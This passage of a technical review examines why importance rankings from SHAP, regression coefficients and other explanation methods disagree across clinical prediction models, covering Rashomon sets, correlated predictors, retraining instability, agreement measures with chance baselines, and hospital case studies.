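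A missing test result can suggest either good health or an obvious illness. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, which lists reasons doctors do or don't order tests, gives examples of both. A missing C-reactive protein result usually means that the patient had no fever and the value would have been normal. A missing shingles antibody result may mean that the rash was so obvious that a test was pointless. In both cases, the model has learned about a doctor's judgement, which is real information but not much help to the doctor who made that judgement. The link between missing results and patients' health may also change when a hospital changes its testing policy.

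### Equally good models with different rankings

Two models can rank predictors differently even when neither captures anything the other misses. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of an event. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose loss (the prediction error minimised in training) is within a chosen margin of the best model's. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that SHAP describes only one model in that set.

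Predictor rankings can also differ between models of the same form. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) started from the intensive-care regression that ranked creatinine 14th of 21 predictors, which they had fitted to data from 17,000 patients. They generated 350 other sets of coefficients whose loss was at most 5% higher, and ranked the predictors in each set by a related Shapley measure, based on how much each predictor reduces the loss. Creatinine was among the top seven in 19 of the 350 models, and haemoglobin and haematocrit, two closely related blood measurements, ranked lower in those 19. All the models had the same form and used the same data, so curves, interactions and missing values cannot explain the difference.

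A margin of 5% is wide for a dataset of that size. If the best model's average loss were 0.2 per patient, a model at the edge of the set would have a total log-likelihood 170 lower, while chance errors in 22 coefficients would typically lower it by only about 11. The data would clearly support the best model over such a model, even if both were accurate enough for a doctor's purposes.

Vaulet and colleagues found a similar disagreement between model types. On their test patients, the regression had an AUC of 0.886 and the boosted trees 0.885. The regression depended mainly on the product of sac size and heartbeat, and embryo length contributed very little. The boosted trees relied most on embryo length, followed by the discrepancy between the pregnancy's age by dates and by ultrasound. All of these predictors reflect whether the pregnancy is developing normally, so the two models may have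 been drawing much the same information from different predictors.

Part of that gap comes from how the predictors were coded. The regression had a separate column for the product of sac size and heartbeat, whereas the trees had only the two original measurements, so SHAP divided the interaction effect between them. Vaulet and colleagues also computed conditional SHAP for the regression, and embryo length rose sharply in importance. This made the charts look more alike without changing the models.

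### How training picks a winner

In boosted trees, the predictor chosen for the first split can absorb most of the signal it shares with a correlated predictor, because later trees fit only what remains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calculates the resulting imbalance for two equally important predictors with correlation r. The predictor chosen first gets 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the other, or 5.3 times when r is 0.9. A corrected formula, which fits the paper's simulations with one-split trees well, gives 2.1 times for the same correlation.

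The ratio is infinite when LASSO drops one of the pair. In a random forest, it approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree chooses separately. A forest and a boosted model can therefore disagree about a correlated pair just because they combine trees differently.

Caraker and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such predictors can be faithful (it matches the fitted model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it has no ties) all at once. If one good model relies more on predictor A and another relies more on B, a ranking that is faithful to both has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must either fail to match one of the models or rank the two predictors as tied.

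Real predictors are rarely interchangeable in this strict sense, so how often the problem arises depends on the data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a public breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 predictors. Two measures of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly unequal importance, and it swapped only 2% of the time. Of all pairs, 37% swapped more than 10% of the time. Some of this swapping came from using different patients for each model, since the figure was 23% when the training and test patients were fixed.

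Neural networks were even less stable: 87% of pairs swapped more than 10% of the time. When the researchers repeated Kernel SHAP on one unchanged network, only 11% of pairs swapped that often, so most of the instability came from retraining. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared several random elements of neural network training and found that the starting weights affected explanations the most.

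### Whether more data helps

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested whether larger samples make explanations more consistent. They used five public datasets, including one with 4,240 people from the Framingham heart study and one on diabetes with 768 people. For each dataset, they kept the three best of 17 types of model. They trained these on increasingly large samples, starting with 16 people, and used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training ten times and leaves out a different tenth of the sample each time. Then they compared the SHAP values on the same test cases.

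Explanations based on fewer than 128 people varied a great deal, and agreement generally improved with more data. Poiret and colleagues measured this trend with rank correlations between sample size and agreement:

| Dataset | Agreement of each model with the consensus | Agreement of one model across folds |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.875 | 0.412 |
| Diabetes | 0.862 | 0.458 |
| Criminal reoffending | 0.766 | 0.889 |
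| Credit | 0.334 | 0.080 |
| Student performance | −0.096 | 0.298 |

The 0.875 means that agreement on the Framingham data rose fairly steadily as the sample grew, but it does not measure how high agreement got. The 0.412 was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.075). The first column is partly circular because the consensus is the average of the same models' SHAP values at the largest sample size, so each model is bound to approach an average that includes itself.

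A sample of 128 patients is also not a safe minimum for a clinical study, because it would contain about 13 events if the event rate were 10%.

Later work suggests that several thousand patients may not be enough to rank correlated predictors consistently. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained neural networks on resampled versions of a Framingham dataset with 4,434 people and only six predictors. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure ranked as the two most important predictors in one network and at the bottom in some others.

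They propose training a single network whose predictions stay close to those of the resampled networks. This made individual predictions more stable with little change in AUC, and they argue that it also preserves interpretability. But they compared its SHAP values with those of one ordinary network. A more relevant test would be to retrain the stabilised network on new samples and see whether its ranking of predictors changed.

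In their kidney donor study, Schliephacke and colleagues found that four models agreed on broad themes but not on individual predictors. They compared a regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on 4,080 donors, with AUCs between 0.842 and 0.861. Age ranked first in all four models, and a marker of kidney function ranked second. But a separate search had chosen around 500 of some 1,100 candidate predictors for each model, and these selections overlapped barely more than random ones would. The candidates included each donor's lowest, highest and last creatinine values, so a model could leave out one and use another. Schliephacke and colleagues warn against reading much into whether a particular predictor appears in a model's top ten.

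When two types of model rank predictors differently, the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much each model's ranking changes when it is retrained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports both comparisons, though for transport rather than medicine. Six types of model, with accuracies less than four percentage points apart, had an average overlap of 0.44 between their top-five lists, where 1 means identical lists and 0.44 means roughly three shared predictors out of five. Two training runs of the same neural network had an overlap of only 0.38, compared with 0.80 for boosted trees. A hospital that compared a regression with one run of such a network could easily mistake the randomness of training for a difference between model types.

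### Finding the cause

An analyst can separate these causes by changing the regression or refitting the models and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Clinical information or noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in SHAP | The ranking changes when the analyst repeats SHAP on the same fitted model with a new background sample | Noise |
| Curvature | Adding a spline (a flexible curve) to the regression improves predictions in new patients and moves the predictor closer to its rank in the complex model | Information about which values are dangerous |
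| Interaction | Adding a product of two predictors has the same result, and the interaction reappears in resampled data | Information about which patients the predictor matters for |
| Missing values | Adding a yes/no predictor for "not tested" to the regression closes much of the gap | Information about doctors' decisions, which may not hold in another hospital |
| Correlated predictors | The models disagree about individual predictors but agree about the combined SHAP values of the group | The group's total is information; the order within it is mostly noise |
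| Unstable training or a small sample | The ranking changes as much between refits of one model as between the two models | Noise, until there is more data |

Repeating SHAP is the easiest check, because the top predictor can change between runs. Hwang and colleagues tested this on explanations of individual predictions from one neural network. The top predictor differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons on a large credit dataset, while on a diabetes dataset the usual top predictor stayed first about 96% of the time.

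Splines and product terms have to improve the model's performance in patients whose data were not used to fit it, because extra terms nearly always improve the fit to the training data. Each spline also adds several columns to the regression, and their SHAP values need to be added together, as with age and its square.

The last two rows of the table require refitting. The usual method is to draw new samples from the original patients with replacement and train the model again on each. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) uses resampling in this way to explore the Rashomon set in a mental health study. Caraker and colleagues suggest first grouping predictors with correlations above 0.5 and then, for suspicious pairs, training at least five models and calculating

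z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)

They treat a pair as unstable if z is below 1.96. But a pair that passes isn't necessarily stable, because z grows with the number of models even if the ranking is no more reliable. By their formula for how often a pair swaps, a pair that just reaches 1.96 would swap in about 19% of refits if z came from five models, and in about 35% if it came from 25. Comparing the average difference directly with its standard deviation is safer. In their data, all 228 pairs whose average difference was more than 1.96 standard deviations swapped less than 5% of the time.

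For pairs that fail, they recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models. In simulated data, this reduced swaps to below 1%. In the breast cancer data, the two measures of nucleus size still swapped 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, presumably because there were only 50 models, so only one average was possible. The chart could show the two measures as one bar, and a doctor would lose nothing.

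Several causes can act at once. In the pregnancy study, the models differed in their interaction terms and their treatment of missing values, and some predictors were correlated. If the rankings still differ after all these checks, the complex model may be using a combination of three or more predictors that the regression leaves out, or it may have fitted chance patterns in its training data. If it predicts no better than the improved regression in new patients, there is little reason to interpret its ranking clinically.

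## How agreement is measured and what hospital data have shown

Two rankings can agree closely by one measure and hardly at all by another, so a published agreement score means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used and what score two random lists would get. This matters especially for hospital studies, whose results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none.

### Ways to compare two lists

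Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use SHAP and similar methods to explain individual predictions. Twenty-one of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They usually meant that the methods ranked different predictors highest, ordered the predictors differently, or disagreed on whether a predictor raised or lowered the risk. All but one thought the sizes of the values could not be compared directly, because each method has its own scale.

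Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures based only on ranks and signs. Top-k overlap (which they call feature agreement) is the share of one list's top k predictors that also appear in the other list's top k. Same-rank agreement counts only the shared predictors that hold the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. For d predictors, it is

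ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [d(d² − 1)]

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Suppose that three methods explain the same patient's risk of death with eight predictors:

| Rank | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Lactate | Age |
| 2 | Lactate | Age | Lactate |
| 3 | Oxygen saturation | Respiratory rate | Oxygen saturation |
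| 4 | Respiratory rate | Oxygen saturation | Sodium |
| 5 | Systolic pressure | Heart rate | Temperature |
| 6 | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Heart rate |
| 7 | Temperature | Sodium | Systolic pressure |
| 8 | Sodium | Temperature | Respiratory rate |

Every predictor raises the patient's risk in all three lists, except that age lowers it in list B. The measures then give:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
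|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, all eight | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Overlap of the top three | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Same rank in the top three | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Same sign in the top three | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

List B is much closer to list A by rank correlation, but list C is closer by every other measure. A doctor whose screen shows only the top three predictors would see no difference between A and C. Spearman's correlation is low for A and C because it weights a swap near the bottom of the list the same as one at the top.

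Different measures of agreement can also give quite different values for the same two rankings. *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* (2026) compares the SHAP rankings of two boosted-tree models for heart-attack patients. The rankings have a correlation of 0.978 and share four of their top five predictors, an overlap of 0.80. The paper also reports a Jaccard index of 0.667, which is the four shared predictors divided by the six that appear in either top five.

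### What two random lists would share

If someone draws two top-k lists at random from d predictors, each predictor in one list has a k/d chance of being in the other. The average overlap is therefore k/d. For top-five lists, it depends heavily on how many predictors the model has:

| Predictors in the model | Average number shared | Chance of sharing at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.6 | 100% |
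| 12 | 2.1 | 31% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Sharing three of the top five is strong evidence of a connection between two rankings of 50 predictors, but it is no evidence when there are only seven predictors. Same-rank agreement has a lower baseline of 1/d, where d is the number of predictors, because that is the probability that a random list puts the same predictor as the other list in any given position. Spearman's correlation averages zero for random lists, but it varies a lot when the lists are short. With seven predictors its standard deviation is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

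Krishna and colleagues compared lists of the top five predictors on one of their datasets, which has seven predictors. Two random top-five lists from that dataset would have an average overlap of 71% and an average same-rank agreement of 14%. They report that the explanation methods tended to score higher on overlap than on same-rank agreement, but random lists would too.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) compares SHAP with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the predictions for similar, artificially generated cases. With 12 predictors, chance alone would put an average of 2.1 predictors in both methods' top fives. Averaged over four disease stages, the methods shared 4.0 of their top five predictors for the random forest but only 2.5 for the logistic regression. Surprisingly, agreement was lowest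 for the simplest model. Some of the mismatch may arise because the SHAP rankings covered many patients, while LIME explained a representative one.

Two models can easily agree more than random lists would, since almost any working model of mortality will rank age highly. A harder test is whether two different models agree as well as two separately trained copies of the same model. Caraker and colleagues predict that two XGBoost models trained separately on the public breast cancer dataset, which has 30 predictors, would rank roughly 27 of the 435 pairs of predictors in a different order and agree on the other 94% or so.

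*Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* (2026) uses predictors with the same names and reports how closely three types of tree model agree. The rank correlations of their SHAP values run from 0.67 to 0.86, which corresponds to agreement on very roughly 74% to 84% of pairs. The differences between model types therefore seem larger than retraining would produce. All three models have the same top three predictors, but XGBoost ranks the perimeter of the largest cell nuclei above their area, while the random forest ranks area above perimeter. These two predictors also swapped places in 48% of comparisons between Caraker and colleagues' retrained models, so their order may have nothing to do with the type of model.

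### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues gave the disagreement problem its name. In their experiments, they kept each model fixed and changed the explanation method. Their two tabular datasets covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven predictors, and 1,000 loan applicants, with 20. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to each. Where the model allowed it, they also used gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For the neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was similar or weaker for the logistic regression.

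Methods also agreed less on the loan data. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because 20 predictors can be ordered in many more ways than seven, and the same-rank agreement expected by chance does fall from 14% with seven predictors to 5% with 20.

Some of the disagreement has a simple mathematical cause. The gradient-based methods form two pairs, which agree strongly within each pair but disagree strongly between pairs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each input, while gradient times input and integrated gradients also account for the patient's own value. In a logistic regression on the log-odds scale, the plain gradient is the coefficient. Integrated gradients give the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and a baseline, which is the Linear SHAP formula if the baseline is the average. The two pairs therefore disagree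 for much the same reason that a list of coefficients can differ from one patient's SHAP values, and both can be correct because sensitivity to an input and that input's contribution are different quantities.

Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of explanations that disagreed. In 86% of responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce explanations that agree, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement gets. Users of such a model could not treat agreement between its explanations as an independent check, because the model was trained to produce it.

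### Two Queensland hospitals

The most detailed comparison on hospital records, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), used two sets of Australian data. The first came from adult wards at the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane. The models used vital signs, summaries of them such as the minimum or slope, age, sex and length of stay to predict whether a patient would trigger a "red flag" deterioration alert in the next eight hours. The second set came from children's admissions in 2019 and 2020, and the models used earlier stays, medication, laboratory tests and demographics to predict readmission within 30 days.

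For each outcome, Brankovic and colleagues trained a LASSO regression, XGBoost and a neural network, and ran each five times. They ranked the LASSO's predictors by their coefficients and explained the other two models with SHAP. They also explained the network with deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which traces the output backwards through the layers and assigns each input a non-negative share. The table counts matches between the top-five lists they published for the first run.

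| Comparison | What changes | Deterioration: shared (same rank) | Readmission: shared (same rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO coefficients and XGBoost SHAP | Both | 2 (2) | 3 (1) |
| LASSO coefficients and network SHAP | Both | 2 (0) | 3 (1) |
| XGBoost SHAP and network SHAP | Model | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
| Network SHAP and network DTD | Measure | 5 (2) | 3 (3) |

The first row is a real example of two measures in conflict. Overlap between the coefficients and XGBoost's SHAP values is higher for readmission (three of five) than for deterioration (two of five), but same-rank agreement is higher for deterioration because length of stay and oxygen saturation come first and second in both lists.

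Two out of five is also more overlap than chance would likely produce. If each of the nine vital signs came with the six kinds of summary that the paper mentions, the deterioration models had more than 60 predictors, and two random top fives would share about 0.4 predictors on average. Some of the mismatched predictors are also closely related. The LASSO's list has minimum systolic pressure where XGBoost's has systolic pressure, and the overlap rises to three if the two count as the same vital sign. For readmission, the LASSO's top five includes both the number of previous stays and its square, and a tree model does not need the squared term.

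A clinician on the team advised against using same-rank agreement because vital signs are so closely related that small changes in their order mean little. The main study therefore uses overlap and rank correlation. The companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), does report same-rank agreement, and describes overall agreement as "generally poor to moderate".

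The companion paper reports the same counts for LASSO coefficients against XGBoost SHAP, two of five and three of five, although its readmission data come from 2015 to 2018. But its neural network had a different design that included convolutional layers, and this changed the DTD explanation of deterioration considerably. Level of consciousness ranked first, although it was not in the main study's top five. The two DTD lists share three predictors, none at the same rank, even though the hospital, dates and explanation method were the same.

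### Agreement about individual patients

Brankovic and colleagues also checked, in patients whose outcome the models had predicted correctly, how often the post-hoc methods (SHAP on XGBoost, and SHAP and DTD on the network) gave the same leading predictors.

| Predictors that have to match | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 84% | 55% |
| Top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |
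| Top three, in any order | Under 3% | Not reported |

A screen that showed only the top predictor would look fairly consistent across methods, while one that showed the top three would almost never be the same. Agreement falls steeply partly because all three predictors must match, so a list that differs only in third place counts as a complete failure. The average overlap among the top three would have been more informative.

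The 84% is hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. Administrative predictors such as length of stay came first in 37% of XGBoost's SHAP explanations, but in only 2.7% of the DTD explanations. If both methods were applied to the same patients, they could agree on the leading predictor at most about two-thirds of the time. The figures may come from different groups of patients. Agreement also unexpectedly fell to 82% when the researchers counted two summaries of the same vital sign as a match, which should only have made matching easier.

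SHAP values from XGBoost and the network usually had the same sign for the most important predictors. The leading predictor's sign matched in 99% of deterioration cases and 97% of readmission cases. For the top five predictors, sign agreement was 0.86 for deterioration and 0.75 for readmission. Across all predictors it was only 0.58 and 0.41, compared with 0.5 for randomly assigned signs. The readmission figure of 0.41 may partly reflect predictors that one of the models never used, whose SHAP values are zero and have no sign.

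### Checking explanations against the alarm

The ward's monitoring system recorded which measurement set off each red flag: blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, or one of two scores for consciousness and sedation. Brankovic and colleagues could therefore compare explanations with an outside record, which most studies of explanations lack. For each correctly predicted alert, they checked whether the leading predictor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, or a summary of that vital sign.

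| Explanation | Match, all cases | Led by an administrative predictor | Match after removing those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Network with SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Network with DTD | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and fits the range of 75% to 80% that the researchers report. Length of stay can never trigger an alarm, so every explanation that put it first was bound to fail the check. XGBoost's explanations did badly because they often led with length of stay. When they named a vital sign, they were right about as often as the network's. (The discussion section gives the proportion of excluded XGBoost cases as 40%, which would make its last figure 80%.)

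Removing these cases makes the methods look better than they would to a nurse, who would still see the explanations that rank length of stay first. A display could instead leave out administrative predictors and show the highest-ranked vital sign for every patient. The 75% to 80% figure doesn't measure how well that would work, because the removed cases may have been harder.

A match rate of 75% should also be compared with a baseline. Guessing at random among six triggers would be right 17% of the time, but always naming the ward's most common trigger could do much better. Naming whichever vital sign was already closest to its alarm limit could also do much better, and it requires no model.

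Brankovic and colleagues did not run this check on the LASSO coefficients, though they could easily have done so by multiplying each coefficient by the patient's difference from the average and taking the largest result. The study therefore can't show whether the regression's explanations identified the trigger better or worse than SHAP did, even though regression was its standard of comparison for the cohort rankings.

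In 2023 the researchers wrote that an explanation could help a clinician who knew little about a patient even if it was right only half the time. The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports almost the same range of match rates, 0.47 to 0.8, but is more critical. It concludes that the explanations are "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions", though they may still offer useful insights. The clinical judgements in the 2023 study came from one specialist, and the team planned to interview more clinicians.

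### Strokes, intensive care and pressure injuries

Other hospital comparisons from the same period didn't all compare the same things, which may be why they seem to disagree about how well explanations match. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* (Levy, Lima and colleagues, 2022) studied skin damage from lying or sitting in one position. *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) used American intensive-care records. *Machine-learning vs. logistic regression for preoperative prediction of medical morbidity* (Michelsen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2023) predicted long stays and readmissions after joint replacement. The table also includes an early comparison on 314 stroke patients.

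| Patients | What was compared | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Regression coefficients, boosted-tree SHAP, network DTD | Both mixed | Age and stroke severity among the most important in every model |
| Pressure injuries (Levy and colleagues) | Standardised coefficients and SHAP on one regression | Measure | Correlation of 0.914 |
| Pressure injuries (Levy and colleagues) | SHAP on regression, forest and XGBoost | Model | Strong correlation, but four notable differences |
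| Intensive care (Stenwig and colleagues) | SHAP on regression, forest, AdaBoost and naive Bayes | Mainly model | Similar rankings, opposite effects of temperature |
| Hip and knee surgery (Michelsen and colleagues) | SHAP on regression and a machine-learning model | Model | Importance differed for two of the ten leading predictors |

The stroke study's design made agreement between coefficients and SHAP values likely, which weakens it as evidence that they agree. It had only seven predictors, and they were weakly correlated. The researchers also left out any yes/no predictor that was present or absent in fewer than about a fifth of patients. This rule removed the predictors most likely to cause a measure gap, because standardised coefficients and mean absolute SHAP differ most for rare findings, as the ratios for one regression showed. The models also predicted about equally well, with AUCs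 from 0.79 to 0.82.

Levy and colleagues analysed 57,227 hospital stays with only 241 pressure injuries. They found a correlation of 0.914 between coefficients and averaged SHAP values and regard it as reassuring, but the algebra of Linear SHAP guarantees a close relationship between the two. The figure is also a Pearson correlation, which uses the values rather than their ranks, so a few very large coefficients can raise it even if the other predictors rank quite differently on the two measures.

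In their comparison of models, the regression had an AUC of 0.91, and the forest and XGBoost each had 0.89. All three relied on friction, mobility and whether the patient was eating by mouth. Nutrition, activity and moisture were important only in the regression, and smoking only in the two tree models. Levy and colleagues worry that a nurse who followed the tree models would pay too little attention to nutrition, which earlier research supports as a risk factor. Some of these differences may come from correlated predictors, since the models had more than one score for the same item, such as a low and an average friction score.

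The intensive-care study has the clearest example of how different models can give conflicting explanations for one patient. Stenwig and colleagues trained four models, with AUCs from 0.816 for naive Bayes (which treats the predictors as independent within each outcome) to 0.871 for the forest. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, was the top predictor in three of the models, and temperature was among the top twelve in all four. But the models differed on how temperature affected the prediction for one patient, who had a temperature of 40.6 °C and survived. It was the second-strongest factor towards predicting survival in the regression and the forest, but the strongest factor towards predicting death in naive Bayes.

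The regression had to fit a straight line to temperature, so if cold patients died more often, it would assign lower risk to very hot ones. The forest could have learned that both extremes are dangerous, but it also associated higher temperatures with lower risk. Naive Bayes had the most medically plausible curve, although its AUC was the worst of the four models. A ranking of mean absolute SHAP values would have hidden these patterns because it drops the signs.

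Some of the differences between these models may not be model gaps, because Stenwig and colleagues did not compute SHAP the same way for every model. For the regression, they assumed correlated predictors, which suggests the conditional version, and they used other algorithms for the remaining models. That choice alone probably doesn't explain the reversal for temperature, since the forest and the regression agreed about it.

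### Results from 2026

Recent studies still find that SHAP values and coefficients from the same regression can rank predictors with negligible differences. *Differential Proteomics to Symbolic Rules* (2026) fits a LASSO-type regression to 100 protein measurements from 111 patients in a lung cancer study and uses the top-ranked proteins to write simple classification rules. Ranking by SHAP and ranking by absolute coefficient led to the same proteins, rules and predictions. As the paper points out, the predictors had been standardised, so the two rankings could differ only because of the shapes of the predictors' distributions.

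SHAP and permutation importance can disagree more. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) uses British primary-care records of older people with several long-term conditions. SHAP ranks age first in both the LASSO and the random forest. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one predictor's values are shuffled among patients, highlights prescriptions and being housebound. By that measure, the forest also gives more weight than the LASSO to individual diagnoses such as dementia and atrial fibrillation. The choice of measure therefore partly determines whether the two models seem to rely on the same predictors.

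The largest recent test of the model gap, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), used 24 datasets, most of them not medical. It compared SHAP values only for cases where a logistic regression and four tree models all made the same yes-or-no prediction. The average rank correlation between SHAP values was 0.68 for pairs of tree models and 0.42 for a tree model paired with the regression. In 87.6% of comparisons between a tree model and the regression, at least one of the top three predictors differed.

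That last figure overstates the disagreement, because two explanations that share two of their top three predictors still count as different. The cases were also matched only on the final decision, so one model could have given a probability of 51% and another 99%. The regression's SHAP values came from Kernel SHAP and the trees' from Tree SHAP, so the 0.42 may partly reflect differences between the two methods.

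Thackshanaramana argues that the gap can't come from random variation in training, because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000. But with its default settings, XGBoost uses all the patients and all the predictors for every tree, so the seed has no effect. If the experiment used those settings, it compared identical models. Thackshanaramana's results for neural networks are a better guide to random variation. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 between a network and a tree model.

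Clinical papers still mix the two gaps, as the thyroid study did when it compared regression coefficients with the SHAP values of tree models. *Clinical-metabolic machine learning model differentiating rheumatoid arthritis from high-inflammatory Sjögren disease* (2026) compares a regression's significance tests with XGBoost's SHAP ranking. AST, a liver enzyme, was not independently significant in the regression but ranked second by SHAP. The paper attributes the difference to a threshold, because AST affected XGBoost's predictions only within a range of high values.

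The threshold may be real, but AST's second-place SHAP ranking makes the two models seem to disagree more than they do. Steroid treatment ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.054, compared with 0.169 for AST and 0.121 for age, which ranked fifth. A predictor that contributes so little could easily miss statistical significance in a regression even without a threshold. Adding a yes/no predictor for high AST to the regression, and testing it on new patients, would show whether XGBoost had detected a real effect that a linear term cannot capture.

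## Why agreement does not show that an explanation is right

Researchers who find that two importance rankings match usually treat the match as support for both. Li and colleagues did so in the septic shock study, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using methods such as LIME and permutation importance alongside SHAP to "confirm robustness". Papers rarely spell out the reasoning, but it seems to be this:

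1. The two rankings match.
2. Independent methods would match only if both were right.
3. So the ranking is right.
4. So clinicians may act on it.

Anyone can check step 1 by measuring the agreement and comparing it with the agreement expected by chance. Step 2 is doubtful because methods applied to the same patients are seldom independent. Steps 3 and 4 depend on what "right" means, since a ranking that is right in one sense can be badly wrong in another.

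### Four meanings of "right"

*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* used deep learning to forecast several diseases and ranked the predictors by SHAP. For COPD, a chronic lung disease, the top predictors included tobacco dependence and chest X-rays. Smoking causes COPD, whereas doctors order chest X-rays when they already suspect a lung problem. A fall-risk assessment was among the top predictors of heart attacks, possibly because it identifies patients who are old and frail. All of these may predict disease well, but doing fewer X-rays or fall-risk assessments would not prevent it.

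| Sense of "right" | What has to be true | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | The model's output depends on the predictors in the way the explanation describes | Change the inputs and see how the output moves |
| Informative about the data | The predictors carry that much information about the outcome in new patients | Retrain without a predictor and compare performance in new patients |
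| Causal | Changing the predictor in a patient would change the outcome | A randomised trial, or an observational study designed to estimate that effect |
| Useful for a decision | Clinicians decide better with the explanation than without it | An experiment with clinicians |

In the same study, blood pressure drugs had high SHAP values for predicting future hypertension. The researchers suspected that patients taking these drugs already had hypertension but that their records lacked the diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, they removed these patients and retrained the model, and its AUC fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922. The original SHAP values may have described the model accurately, and they were very useful for finding a fault in the data, but they did not help forecast new disease.

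Agreement between a regression's coefficients and a forest's SHAP values is poor evidence that the SHAP values describe the forest correctly. The coefficients describe the regression correctly by definition, because they are part of its formula. Whether the SHAP values describe the forest correctly depends only on the forest. If the two models use the predictors differently, correct rankings of the predictors should differ too. Agreement is therefore more plausibly evidence about the data, provided that the two models would not both make the same mistake.

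### When two methods share a mistake

Suppose two methods each correctly identify the most informative of 20 predictors 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 predictors, they will agree on the right predictor 49% of the time and on a wrong one about 0.5% of the time, so 99% of their matches will be right.

Now suppose that a fifth of datasets contain a flaw that leads both methods to the same wrong predictor. In the rest, each method is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps its overall success rate at 70%. When the two methods agree, they are now right only 75% of the time, which is hardly better than the 70% for one method alone.

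A regression and a forest trained on the same hospital records can easily share a flaw, because they learn from the same patients, laboratory errors and candidate predictors, and often from the same coded columns. Adding more models does not help with a flaw like the suspect PT values in the septic shock data, since they would all learn from the same values.

### A gene label that carried no information

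González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, found that several models made the same mistake. Neoantigens are fragments of mutated protein, called peptides, that appear on tumour cells but not on healthy ones. A personalised cancer vaccine can include only a few dozen, so developers must choose those most likely to provoke an immune response. González used 199 peptides that laboratories had already tested, 129 of which had provoked a response.

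The models had seven predictors. Four described the peptide's length and the position of its mutation. The others were the type of tumour, the gene the peptide came from, and the HLA allele, which is the version of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell's surface. González trained twelve model families with five settings each, then computed each predictor's share of the total mean absolute SHAP.

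| Models | Share for the gene | Share for the HLA allele |
|---|---|---|
| Five families with a separate weight for each gene | 69–82% | 8–14% |
| Six tree-based families | 0–4% | 37–60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20% | 23% |

The five families in the first row were logistic regression, a second linear classifier of the same form, linear discriminant analysis, a support vector machine and a neural network. The six tree-based families included a single decision tree, forests and boosted trees. Nearest neighbours, which classifies a peptide by its similarity to known ones, fell in between.

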